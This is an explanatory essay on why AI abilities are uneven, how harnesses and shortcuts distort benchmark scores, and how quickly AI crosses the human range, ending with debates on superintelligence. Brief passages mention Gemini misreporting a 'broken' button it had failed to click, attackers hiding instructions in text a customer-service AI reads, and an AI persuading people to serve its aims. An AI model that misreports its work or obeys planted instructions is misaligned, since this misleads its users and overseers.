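Training data cover some skills far better than others. Mitchell notes that GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones, probably because it had already seen the earlier ones. Mitchell also describes a school problem in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 190, because the size of the kiwis is irrelevant. Researchers at Apple found that every model they tested did substantially worse when a problem contained an irrelevant detail like this. Most textbook exercises give only numbers that the solution needs, so a model that has learned from them may subtract the five.

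Reinforcement learning adds to the unevenness by favouring skills that a program can check. A model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. This works well in mathematics, where the program can compare results, and in software, where it can run tests. Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, contrasts this with planning a child's summer (Toner, *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, talk, October 2025). Parents have to weigh camp dates, reviews and the plans of the child's friends. This is not intellectually demanding, but it is hard to write a program that scores the result.

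*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests for AI, similarly argues that reasoning models can automate work in any field where they have enough knowledge and get exact feedback on whether they are right. Providing both is expensive, so developers start with the fields they expect to be profitable. This explains much of the unevenness in AI abilities. Developers can give a model thousands of mathematical problems with known answers. Ethan Mollick tried to cut the 182-page economics paper a model wrote, but no program could have given the model that feedback.

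Text also records people's actions much better than how they decided on them. *Cognitive Dark Matter*, by Patrick Mineault, Thomas Griffiths and Sean Escola, is named after mental processes that shape behaviour but leave little trace in training data, such as noticing that a plan is failing or judging one's own limits. The researchers asked three leading models of late 2025 to write a web page for practising chess endgames with checkmate in one move. The models could program a board with draggable pieces, but they often set up positions that cannot occur in chess. When the researchers pointed out the mistakes to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, it kept using the same approach, although it could have checked the positions with a chess library that its program had already loaded. A novice might have struggled with the draggable pieces but would have checked that the endgames worked.

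The researchers propose training models on recordings of people thinking aloud, on eye movements and on brain activity. They suggest collecting about 500 hours of data before deciding whether to do this on a large scale. Until someone tries such training, the chess example shows only that models lack a habit that people have, not that they need data from human minds to acquire it.

### Memory, images and practical work

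A conversation does not change the model itself. If a user corrects a chatbot, the correction lasts only while it remains in the text the model can read, and the next session starts without it unless the product saves notes. *Cognitive Dark Matter* contrasts teenagers, who learn to drive in about a dozen hours, with models, which developers have to retrain on massive datasets to add new knowledge.

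The lack of memory matters most in jobs that depend on unwritten context. One of Toner's colleagues manages their research centre's finances through awkward university web portals, and has to know which guidance is out of date and whom to ask for an exception. Nobody could paste all of this into a chatbot, but a new employee would learn it over the first few months.

Models have also handled images less well than text. The best models of 2024 answered about half of a set of PhD-level science questions correctly but struggled to tell whether two lines crossed once or twice. One plausible reason is that captions usually name what a picture shows but seldom give exact positions. The problem persisted in GPT-5, which did far better at the hidden-token game when it also got the boxes as text. It also affects office work. In AI Village, an experiment in which models operate computers, Gemini reported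 that the "publish" button of its online shop was broken, when Gemini had failed to click it properly.

Toner adds two causes that depend more on the job than on the model. The first is that some jobs involve adversaries. A customer-service system may meet people who try to trick it, for instance by hiding instructions in text it will read, while a scientist who uses AI for research has no such opponent. The second is that some jobs depend on physical work. Toner's husband, a chemist, builds a part, finds out why it doesn't quite work and builds another. Toner doubts that an AI system without such experience could match the advice of a senior scientist over a video call, although giving that advice counts as "cognitive" work. Both causes would make AI's usefulness uneven even if its abilities on tests were even.

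### One model, two scores

A test can also make a system look weaker than it is. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of puzzle games on a grid of coloured squares. Players get no instructions, so they have to find out by experiment what the controls do and how to win. If a typical successful person needs $h$ moves to finish a level and the AI system needs $a$, its score for that level is

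$$S = \min\left(1.15, \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

A system scores 25% if it takes twice as many moves as the person. The testers stop it after about five times as many moves as the person took, when finishing would still earn it 4%. The best score at release was 0.5%, by Claude Opus 4.6, so that model must have left most levels unfinished.

Part of the reason was the harness, the software that feeds a model its tasks and manages its memory. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders report that the standard harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When they kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

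OpenAI had an interest in this result, but the test's designers, ARC Prize, later found an even larger effect. Their *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September 2026, reports scores on games that the public cannot see. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves, and 99.9% with a harness that preserves its reasoning and summarises long conversations. With the second harness, it scored 96.7% even when its reasoning effort was set to "none".

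The people who set the human baseline could remember why they had made their last move. A model that loses its reasoning after each move is taking a harder test, so its low score is partly a failure of performance. ARC Prize still has a good reason to report the standard result, which compares models from different companies under the same conditions. The higher score is more relevant for estimating what people could do with Astra because, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, any developer can switch on the same features.

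A harness can also supply competence that the model lacks. On one game Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with a harness that researchers had designed around a few of the public games. On another game it scored 0% with or without the harness. The researchers' understanding of the games probably accounts for much of the 97.1%. Preserving a model's reasoning adds none of that understanding, so Astra's 99.9% is better evidence of the model's own ability.

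ARC Prize states that humans can solve 100% of the games, by which it means that at least two of about ten testers finished each one. OpenAI estimates from the game records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones. Astra may therefore have beaten the average person even with the standard harness.

### Right answers from shortcuts

A good score can also be misleading. Mitchell describes a neural network that was highly accurate at telling malignant skin lesions from harmless ones. Photographs of malignant lesions often included a ruler, and the network was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant when one was present. Removing the rulers would reduce the network's accuracy, but not that of a doctor who had scored equally well.

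The two earlier ARC tests, which consist of static puzzles on coloured grids, may have had a subtler problem, which is that their hidden puzzles were too similar to ones the models had trained on. Models receive the grids as numbers. When the testers tried Gemini 3, its reasoning used the puzzles' colour code, calling 3 green and 6 magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the name of the test. *ARC-AGI-3* takes this as strong evidence that the model had trained on ARC data, and suggests that developers could generate millions of similar puzzles and train on the solutions. The use of the colour code shows that Gemini had been exposed to such puzzles, but not how much this improved its performance.

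The private ARC-AGI-3 games differ deliberately from the public ones, so this shortcut should work less well there, though it may still help. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July 2026. Anthropic has not explained the gain, but The Decoder considers targeted data labelling and reinforcement learning plausible reasons. Astra's improvement was narrower than its ARC score suggests. According to The Next Web, the testing company Artificial Analysis gave it the same overall score as the model it replaced and found it worse at banking support and scientific programming. A large gain in general learning ability should have raised more of these scores.

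### Whether the gaps will close

The ARC tests are a useful record for this question because their designers look for tasks that are ["easy for humans, hard for AI"]. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) states that aim, and the later scores come from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and the Astra report.

| Test | Released | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | about 20% (2020 competition winner) | 97.5% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) |
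| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 24% (2025 competition winner) | 90.4% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, at release) | 62.7% or 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

The table mixes competition entries with large commercial models, so it shows the pace only roughly. Still, the third test lasted about six months. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing more moves than people even after they learned to win. But with the harness that preserved its reasoning, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels.

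This record is evidence against treating a current weakness as permanent. It also weakens one argument in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, which still cited the ARC series in August 2026 as evidence that models struggle with unfamiliar rules. But the games have fixed rules and a clear signal for winning, so reinforcement learning should do well on them. Success on these games is therefore little evidence about how models will handle tasks involving summer camps or university finances.

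Toner expects AI to keep improving but remain uneven. AI could still eventually surpass people at most things, but Toner argues that the order in which abilities arrive, and the time between them, will matter a great deal. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gives a deeper reason to expect the unevenness to last. Mitchell quotes him as saying that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", a difference he called very fundamental.

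People who expect the unevenness to disappear often imagine a "drop-in remote worker", a system that can do everything a person can do from a computer. Toner cites, as an extreme example, a chart by Leopold Aschenbrenner that labels GPT-2 a preschooler, GPT-3 an elementary schooler and GPT-4 a smart high schooler, then extends the line to an automated AI researcher. The chart relies on the scale assumption. GPT-4 knew far more law than any high schooler but was worse at counting letters, so its place on the line is little help in predicting which abilities come next.

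A better argument is that AI systems will soon do AI research and can then repair their own weaknesses. Toner accepts that this may be right. Automated researchers could write training problems for thousands of neglected skills, which would remove the gaps that exist only because nobody has paid to close them. They would have more trouble where nobody can tell a good result from a bad one. To improve a model's business strategy, a researcher, human or AI, needs to know which strategies worked, and finding out can take years.

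METR's time horizons offer some evidence that fast progress can leave a difference from people intact. *Cognitive Dark Matter* compares the length of task that a system completes 80% of the time with the length it completes half the time. If the risk of failure were the same in every minute of work, the ratio would be

$$\frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 0.32$$

The ratio has stayed at about 0.2 for models from GPT-4 to Anthropic's Mythos, although the 50% horizon grew from 4 minutes to 16 hours. For people it is about 0.04, so their success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer. The researchers infer that models make fewer mistakes than before but have not become much better at recovering from them. However, the human figure pools people of different skill. Less skilled people fail early while more skilled people keep going, which would lower the ratio even if no one ever recovered from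 a mistake.

Another study suggests that better models can be more uneven. In *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026) asked 30 versions of 19 models for as many distinct ideas as possible on 155 scientific questions. The stronger models produced many ideas on some questions and few on others, while the weak ones produced few on every question. But a model that averages two ideas per question has little room to vary, so some of the extra spread follows from the higher average. The study had no human participants, so it cannot show whether the models moved closer to the human pattern. Groups of models did better than any single model, which suggests that users can fill some gaps by combining models, without waiting for developers to close them.

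Most likely, individual gaps will keep closing quickly while AI abilities overall stay uneven, as long as developers improve models mainly on what they can measure. A model that learned lasting skills from a few examples, as people do, would change this more than one that scored higher on another set of puzzles.

### Easy tasks that models still fail

Some language models still miscount the letters in words. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, October 2026) tested eight open models on how many characters various words contain. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models were right for 97.7% of English words that form a single token but only 46.2% of those with six or more. With reasoning, accuracy still fell from 100% to 75%. Words with more tokens are also longer and so harder to count, but length probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Tokenizers cut random strings into smaller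 pieces than English words of the same length. Across all tasks, 25 comparisons between the two showed a clear difference, and the random strings were easier in 23 of them.

The models did far worse when they had to copy the text between two numbered character positions in a document of a few hundred words. The best model succeeded 6.75% of the time. A patient person could do the task with a pencil, though many would lose count, and one line of code can do it. Larni and colleagues tested only models with up to about 32 billion parameters, so their results don't show that the largest commercial models fail too.

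Wu and colleagues tested the best-documented weakness of stronger models, which is going along with simple requests that cannot work. Anthropic has released models since Claude Opus 4.7, the best performer in that test, so the failure rate may have fallen.

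## Whether humans occupy a narrow range of intelligence

AI systems went from nearly 0% to nearly 100% on the ARC-AGI-3 games in about six months. Some people expect AI to improve as quickly in intelligence as a whole, passing from below the least intelligent person to above the most intelligent before anyone has time to react. Their forecast depends on the human range, the span between the weakest and the strongest human performance on a task. An improving system will cross a narrower range sooner.

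Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued in his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model* that humans occupy a narrow range of intelligence. He observed that people deal only with other people, so they picture a scale that runs from the "village idiot" to Einstein. He drew a much longer line, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end. Einstein and the village idiot have the same brain parts, so he thought the gap between them was tiny compared with the gap between the village idiot and a chimpanzee.

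Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, saw the drawing in 2006 and objected that Einstein belonged far to the right. Yudkowsky thought something like a planet-sized computer belonged there. Yudkowsky has a good case that Einstein is nowhere near the limit, since people have trillions of synapses and still need their full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers. But Einstein's distance from the limit does not determine how far apart people are in intelligence.

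The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the comparison to a larger audience in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he wrote that a dumb and a clever person have "nearly indistinguishable minds" (passage reproduced at organism.earth). Brundage (2015) writes in *Taking superintelligence seriously* that Bostrom did not rule out a slow rise from human-level AI to superintelligence, but thought people should take the possibility of a fast or moderate one seriously.

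### From similar brains to sudden progress

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander illustrated the forecast with invented dates in Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017). If AI reaches the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030, someone who spaces the levels evenly will expect it to match an average person in 2040 and Einstein in 2050. If Yudkowsky's drawing is right, it might match the average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day.

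This conclusion assumes that if two brains are similar, it takes little engineering to get from a machine like one to a machine like the other. Katja Grace's research group, AI Impacts, rejects this premise in *The range of human intelligence*. Each generation acquires new harmful mutations, and natural selection removes them only gradually, so people would differ in intelligence even if the human brain were very hard to improve on. Breaking a random part usually makes a machine worse, but that doesn't mean adding a random part will make it better. In the extreme case, a brain-dead person's brain has much the same structure as a living person's, yet nobody would conclude that it is easy to turn an AI as capable as the first into one as capable as the second.

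The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014) made a different objection in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*. He accepted that Einstein and the village idiot are close together compared with a person and a mouse. But he pointed out that researchers know less about what made Einstein exceptional than about the abilities everyone shares, because minds like Einstein's are rare. AI could therefore take longer to get from the village idiot's level to Einstein's than the small gap between them suggests.

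These arguments show that brain anatomy is a poor way to predict how quickly AI will progress through the human range, but they don't show that progress will be slow.

### How long machines took to cross

AI Impacts also looked at how long machines had taken to get from beginner level to the level of the best people.

| Task | Beginner level | Best human level | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 |
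| Draughts (checkers) | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | over 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | about 20 |
| Diagnosing diabetic eye disease | 1996 (just below expert) | 2016 | 20 |
| Classifying photographs (ImageNet) | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

The chess figures use Elo ratings, which rise with wins and fall with losses. A beginner has about 800, and Magnus Carlsen reached the human record of 2882 in 2014. The program Rybka passed that level in 2006, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). The date when programs reached beginner level is less certain, because it comes from a chart by Hans Moravec that gives no source. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) similarly relies on informed guesses for the early Go programs, which didn't play in tournaments.

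Korzekwa (2020) used a lenient standard to set the end date for StarCraft, a video game of military strategy. The date is based on the victory of DeepMind's AlphaStar over one strong professional, which shows that AlphaStar played at a high professional level but not that it surpassed the best players. Many observers also thought AlphaStar won because it could control the game faster and more accurately than any person, and Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, considers this mostly correct.

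The medical example covers only the top of the human range. The first program, in 1996, detected 88.4% of diseased eyes and correctly cleared 83.5% of healthy ones. Eye doctors averaged 82% and 95%, and Google's 2016 program achieved 97.5% and 93.4%. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* describes this progress as taking about ten years, although the two programs are 20 years apart. The field as a whole may not have crossed the range even by 2016. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a later comparison of seven programs on the same 311,604 images, in which most did no better than human graders and the weakest detected only 51% of cases.

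ImageNet, a contest in naming what a photograph shows, is the clearest case of machines crossing the human range quickly. Five untrained volunteers got between 74% and 89% right, with a median of 81%, and a person who had practised on hundreds of images got about 95%, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020). Machines took more than 14 years to reach the untrained level, then three years to get from there to the practised person's level. But few people train for ImageNet, so its human range may look narrow because nobody knows how well a dedicated expert would do.

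Calendar time can also exaggerate the difficulty of crossing the human range. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reports that after Samuel's draughts program won a publicised game in 1962, people wrongly believed the game was solved, and researchers largely ignored it for more than 25 years. The university's *Project Milestones* dates the start of its own program, Chinook, to 1989 and its man-machine title to 1994. Chinook won the title when the champion, Marion Tinsley, withdrew through illness after six draws, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020). A forecaster who counted only the years of serious work would get a much shorter crossing than 38 years.

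The average pace also hides variation within a single crossing of the human range. Go programs took over 30 years to cross it, but the last part took only about six months. As late as September 2015, no program had beaten a professional in an even game, and in March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1.

Despite these problems, the record is strong evidence against a forecast of one day. It is much weaker evidence that other crossings will take decades, because most of the slow examples are games.

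### Testing the explanations for slow crossings

Alexander found Yudkowsky's argument convincing, and later the figures from AI Impacts too. He considered several ways to reconcile them. One was mutations, but he objected that they explain why people differ, not why the differences look large compared with the gap between a mouse and a person.

Another possibility is that people use their brains very inefficiently for recent inventions such as chess. Alexander compares the brain to a powerful gaming computer that is locked so that it runs only Minecraft, on which a child has built a slow calculator out of blocks. Good chess players may have found a way to use more of the brain's power. If so, people should differ greatly at chess but little at tasks the brain evolved to do. ImageNet fits this prediction, since people evolved to recognise objects and machines crossed the human range quickly,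 but driving does not. Driving relies on seeing and moving, yet in 2017 Alexander thought self-driving cars had been stuck for some time between the worst and the best human drivers. They later became much safer than people, but only after many years of tests on public roads.

Alexander also suggested that a machine may be far above people at some parts of a task and far below them at others. Suppose driving needs quick reactions, navigation and good judgement in odd situations, and that a machine needs only two years to go from the worst human level (0) to the best (100) in each. It starts to cross the human range in reactions in 2000, in navigation in 2010 and in judgement in 2020. If its overall level is the average of the three, it has these scores:

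| | 2000 | 2002 | 2012 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the three skills | 0 | 33 | 67 | 100 |
| Weakest skill | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The machine crosses the human range quickly in each of the three skills, but its overall level takes 22 years to cross. If the overall level depends on the weakest skill instead, the machine looks well below the human range for 20 years and then crosses all of it in two.

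Alexander accepted that this happens, but found it surprising that the average so often falls within the human range. A reader replied under the post that people compare humans with machines only where both have a chance of winning. Nobody holds a contest between a person and a spreadsheet, for example. This reply is convincing, and it means that a list of famous contests will contain too many slow crossings of the human range.

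His last suggestion was that the human range is enormous. On an invented scale where a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200, a project that started from zero and gained four points a year would match a chimpanzee after 5 years and Einstein after 50. It would spend more than 37 of those years between the village idiot and Einstein. These timings depend entirely on the scores chosen. In *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), Alexander had used a similar scale with chimpanzees at 30 and the village idiot at 60.

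Alexander found that brain volume in a sample of 46 men ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, while chimpanzees have 275 to 500. The largest and smallest of these men differ by nearly as much as the smallest man and a large chimpanzee. He rightly called brain volume a very weak proxy for intelligence. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, puts the correlation between brain size and intelligence in people at about one-third, so size accounts for only about a ninth of the variation in intelligence.

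The gradual improvement of chess programs has a simpler explanation that needs no theory about human brains. Early programs searched through possible moves, and the number of positions multiplies with every extra move they look ahead, so faster computers made them stronger only gradually. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* attributes 30–50% of the recent improvement to hardware and the rest to better algorithms.

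None of these explanations covers every case. Weak algorithms and long neglect explain much about the board games, but uneven skills seem to explain driving better.

### The width depends on the scale

People can disagree about how wide the human range is because they measure different things. In 1935 the psychologist David Wechsler compared the best and worst of every thousand people on abilities with a natural zero, such as running speed, and often found a ratio of only two or three to one. In a 1957 study cited by AI Impacts, the physicist William Shockley found that the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive.

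Both can be true. If a discovery depends on six skills whose effects multiply, someone who is 1.5 times as good as a colleague at each will produce

$$1.5^6 \approx 11.4$$

times as much. A narrow range in each skill then becomes a wide range in output, and probably in economic value as well.

Measuring learning speed gives yet another result. In a 1960s experiment on picking the odd object out of a set, monkeys needed 1,470 trials to learn the task, children aged four to six needed 760, and the best people needed 138. The difference between monkeys and children (710 trials) is slightly larger than the difference between children and the best people (622), but the second gap is much larger as a ratio (5.5 to 1 against 1.9 to 1). However, some of the gap between children and the best people is due to age, and one old experiment isn't enough to establish whether the human range is narrow.

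One can also choose a scale on which people hardly differ. A reader at Overcoming Bias proposed the "sentience quotient", a logarithmic measure that puts every human at about 13 and allows a superintelligence to reach 50. Another reader pointed out that it measures how efficiently something processes information, so a simple electronic switch can score about 23 without being intelligent.

### Chess on two scales

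Chess allows a direct comparison between a rating and a test score. Elo ratings predict how many points a player will take from an opponent, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw. Against Carlsen at his peak, a program with rating $R$ can expect a share of

$$E = \frac{1}{1+10^{(2882-R)/400}}$$

| Year | Program's rating | Expected score against Carlsen |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 800 | 0.0006% |
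| 1984 | 1631 | 0.07% |
| 2006 | 2902 | 53% |
| 2020 | 3558 | 98% |

The 1984 rating belongs to a program for small computers. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* takes this rating from a Swedish rating list. The ratings come from different sources, so the comparison is approximate.

The 1984 program had covered 40% of the human range on the rating scale but almost none of it on the score scale, since it would still have lost practically every game to Carlsen. If a program had gained the same number of rating points every year from 1957 to 2006, it would have scored below 1% against him for the first 30 years and then climbed to 50% in the next 19. People who watched only those results would have seen a long failure followed by sudden success, even though the program's rating had risen steadily.

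Neither scale measures how much work it takes to get from beginner to champion. Grace estimates that chess programs gain 30 to 60 points each time their hardware doubles in power. At that rate, a program would need between 35 and 69 doublings to go from 800 to 2882 through hardware alone. She also makes a very rough estimate that people would gain about 300 points if their brains doubled in size, so the same climb would take seven doublings, or a brain 128 times as large. Champions' brains are not 128 times as large as beginners' brains, so the difference in skill must come mostly from other things, including years of practice.

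A program can practise much faster than a person. The version of AlphaGo that DeepMind revealed in October 2017 learned only by playing against itself, and a single training run took it from random moves to beyond the best human player. Researchers had needed decades to find a method that could do this. A system can therefore cross the range of human ability very quickly even when the field took a long time to develop it.

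### Mathematics in fourteen months

A recent crossing in mathematics looks much more like what Yudkowsky predicted. Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a benchmark from Epoch AI, consists of research-level math problems. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best AI system solved about 5% of them when the tier launched in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch AI declared the test saturated.

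The two scores come from different sets of problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, after a review found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Even if errors at that rate had caused correct answers to be marked wrong in 2025, about half of the rise would remain.

The 14 months cover only the top of the human range, much like the last months of AlphaGo's rise. Most people would score zero on research-level mathematics, so the system that solved 5% was already ahead of nearly everyone. Mathematics also suits AI training unusually well.

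AI has improved far more slowly at physical skills. AI Impacts judged some years ago that robots handled objects about as well as the clumsiest and slowest people, and there were still no capable household robots by early 2026. AI's results on FrontierMath are therefore good evidence that it can cross part of the human range quickly, but they don't help much in predicting when it will cross the rest.

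### What Yudkowsky later conceded

In 2025, someone wrote on the social network X that the chart of the village idiot and Einstein was completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance between the two, which he attributed partly to youthful idealism. But he added that AI had covered that distance in about five years, less than 7% of the field's 75-year history, and that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, both released in 2024. He also said he had won a bet against peers who expected slower progress.

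Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, welcomed the admission. He had long considered this claim the most obvious mistake Yudkowsky and his colleagues had made about AI, and complained that they had never publicly acknowledged it. Another commenter objected that the essay had been about how much intelligence is possible, not about how fast AI would improve. Shlegeris agreed that he had been careless, but Yudkowsky then confirmed that he himself had been wrong about how long AI would take to get from one level to the other.

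The commenter was right about the 2008 essay, whose claim about the room for intelligence above Einstein's still stands. But the forecast that others drew from it has proved inaccurate. Five years is a short time in the history of AI, as Yudkowsky says, but it is hundreds of times longer than a few days, and it gives governments and companies time to respond.

His five years also depend on when AI is judged to have reached the village idiot's level, and that depends on which skills count. A language model that knows more law than most lawyers but recommends walking to the car wash to get a car washed is above the village idiot in one respect and below in another.

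### Preschoolers, high schoolers and researchers

Charts that compare AI models with schoolchildren depend on the same unstated decision. The best known, which Helen Toner criticised, is from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024). Its vertical axis shows effective compute, the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for better algorithms. The chart matches GPT-2 (2019) to a preschooler and GPT-4 (2023) to a smart high schooler, and Aschenbrenner expected another jump of that size by about 2027.

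Researchers can estimate effective compute, which has grown enormously, while the school ages are Aschenbrenner's own impressions. They give readers who had used neither model a useful sense of how much better GPT-4 was than GPT-2. But they also imply that a model can do everything a younger child can, since high schoolers were once preschoolers. GPT-4 lacked many of the abilities that younger children have.

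The chart also shows that a wide human range is compatible with rapid progress. Yudkowsky mocked academics who spaced the village idiot, the average human, the college professor and Einstein evenly along a line. Aschenbrenner spaces his levels similarly, yet he forecast rapid progress because he expected effective compute to keep multiplying.

### How much warning people would get

The time a system spends in the human range depends on the width of the range, $W$, and the system's speed, $v$, measured on the same scale:

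$$T = \frac{W}{v}$$

In chess, the human range spans about 2,100 rating points and programs improved by 43 points a year, so they took about 49 years to cross it. At ten times that speed, they would have taken about five. AI Impacts accepts that past crossings would be a less reliable guide if AI systems began to improve themselves, since the speed of improvement, $v$, could then rise sharply.

People who believe the range is narrow expect little or no warning, so they think developers have to solve the main safety problems before AI reaches human level because there will be no time afterwards. If progress turns out to be gradual, they may have overestimated the danger. People who believe the range is wide expect years of increasingly capable systems, during which they can study failures and write rules. They may put off precautions that also take years to prepare.

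Both expectations are unreliable because AI's abilities are uneven, so it doesn't reach human level all at once. AI passed the best people at chess in 2006, at Go in 2017 and on many mathematical problems by 2026, while robots remained clumsier than children. Passing people at some tasks gives some warning that AI may pass them at others, but it doesn't show which will come next or when.

There may also be no warning when a task needs several skills at once. As in the driving example, a system may fail the whole task for years while already exceeding people at most of its parts. Someone who tests only the whole task will see no progress until the system gains the last missing skill, and may then have very little time to respond. Testing each part separately would show how much is still missing.

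## Picturing superintelligence as a human genius

Testing an AI system's abilities separately produces a long list of scores, from which it is hard to imagine what the system will do next. A person is much easier to imagine, so people discussing superintelligence often think of Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann and ask what someone even cleverer could achieve. People who fear advanced AI and people who find the fear silly both reason this way, and they reach opposite conclusions.

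### Geniuses who did not take over the world

François Chollet, the software engineer who later designed the first ARC test, published *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* in November 2017. An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical runaway process in which each AI system designs a better one. Chollet argued that if brainpower determined what people achieve, those with extremely high IQs would solve supposedly unsolvable problems and take over the world, which they don't. He thought circumstances mattered more, because a gifted person 10,000 years ago, who never learned to read and spoke a language of fewer than 5,000 words, could not have achieved much.

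This observation is compatible with intelligence being very useful. Suppose, for illustration, that IQ correlates at 0.3 with power over other people. Someone four standard deviations above the mean in IQ, about one person in 30,000, would on average be only $0.3 \times 4 = 1.2$ standard deviations above the mean in power, or roughly in the top 12%. Most people that intelligent would lead fairly ordinary lives, even though their intelligence helped them.

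The programmer Maciej Cegłowski gave a funnier version of the argument in a Zagreb talk, Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016). He argued that Stephen Hawking could not have talked a cat into a carrier, however well he understood cats, and that an AI system on a server would likewise have to talk people into doing what it wanted. Einstein could have picked the cat up, but his intelligence would not have helped him do it. Cegłowski added that Australian soldiers with machine guns had failed to defeat the emus in the 1930s. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (June 2026) repeated the Hawking example approvingly.

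Cegłowski's cat example is funny, but it is a weak argument. Unlike cats, people can follow an explanation or accept the promise of a bribe next week. A cat may also win a particular struggle, but people decide where most pet cats live, what they eat and whether they have kittens. They do this with doors, tinned food and vets, all of which took intelligence to produce. Cegłowski is right that intelligence does not guarantee success in a particular encounter, but that is a much weaker claim than saying intelligence gives little power.

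Eliezer Yudkowsky had warned in 2008 against treating Einstein as the top of the scale. He applied the warning to Chollet in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger than other people's, and it did not run 10,000 times faster. It probably had no complex new machinery either. If an ability needs ten inherited parts and half the population has each part, the share of people with all ten is

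$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} = \frac{1}{1024}$$

Natural selection can hardly favour an ability that rarely works, so complex machinery has to be nearly universal in a species. People are therefore all variations on one design, and the best of them do not mark the limit of what other designs can do. Yudkowsky notes that the cleverest chimpanzees can't build rockets, yet nobody concludes from this that humans can't reach the Moon. He also points out that no human could work out Go alone and then beat the world's best players, but AlphaGo Zero did so in three days.

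This defeats the argument that human geniuses show a limit on what AI can do. The chimpanzee comparison is weaker as evidence that a single AI system would be powerful, because humans needed hundreds of thousands of people and several centuries of physics to reach the Moon. Chollet could say that this supports his point about circumstances. Yudkowsky answers that an AI system could hold much of what a civilisation knows and work through it much faster. Whether he is right depends on how AI systems differ from people, and facts about human geniuses such as Einstein can't settle that.

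### Whether "smarter than humans" means anything

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, objects to the idea of a scale with geniuses near the top. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017), he asks readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel, which nobody knows how to do. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but many of its other abilities are weaker than ours. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept and that AI systems will be "artificial aliens", better than people in some ways and worse in others.

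He is right about the squirrel, but his conclusion doesn't follow. Let $x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_n$ be a machine's scores on $n$ different abilities and $y_1, y_2, \ldots, y_n$ the best human scores. If

$$x_i > y_i \quad \text{for every } i$$

then the machine is better than the best people at everything on the list, and nobody needs to combine the scores into one number to say so. What the missing scale does rule out is a ranking of two minds that each win on some abilities. Most comparisons between people and current AI systems are of this kind.

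Kelly also argues that no machine will ever win on every ability, because engineers have to make trade-offs and a mind that does everything will do nothing as well as a specialist. After 200 years of industry, machines as a class can outrun, outlift and outcut any person, but no one machine beats an average person at every physical task. This is a serious argument, though trade-offs are strict only when resources are fixed. A larger AI model can improve at both programming and law, and the benchmark studies found that models better at one thing are usually better at others. CITP Blog's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, from a technology policy centre at Princeton, also finds Kelly's case unconvincing and says that machines might well overtake people within our lifetimes.

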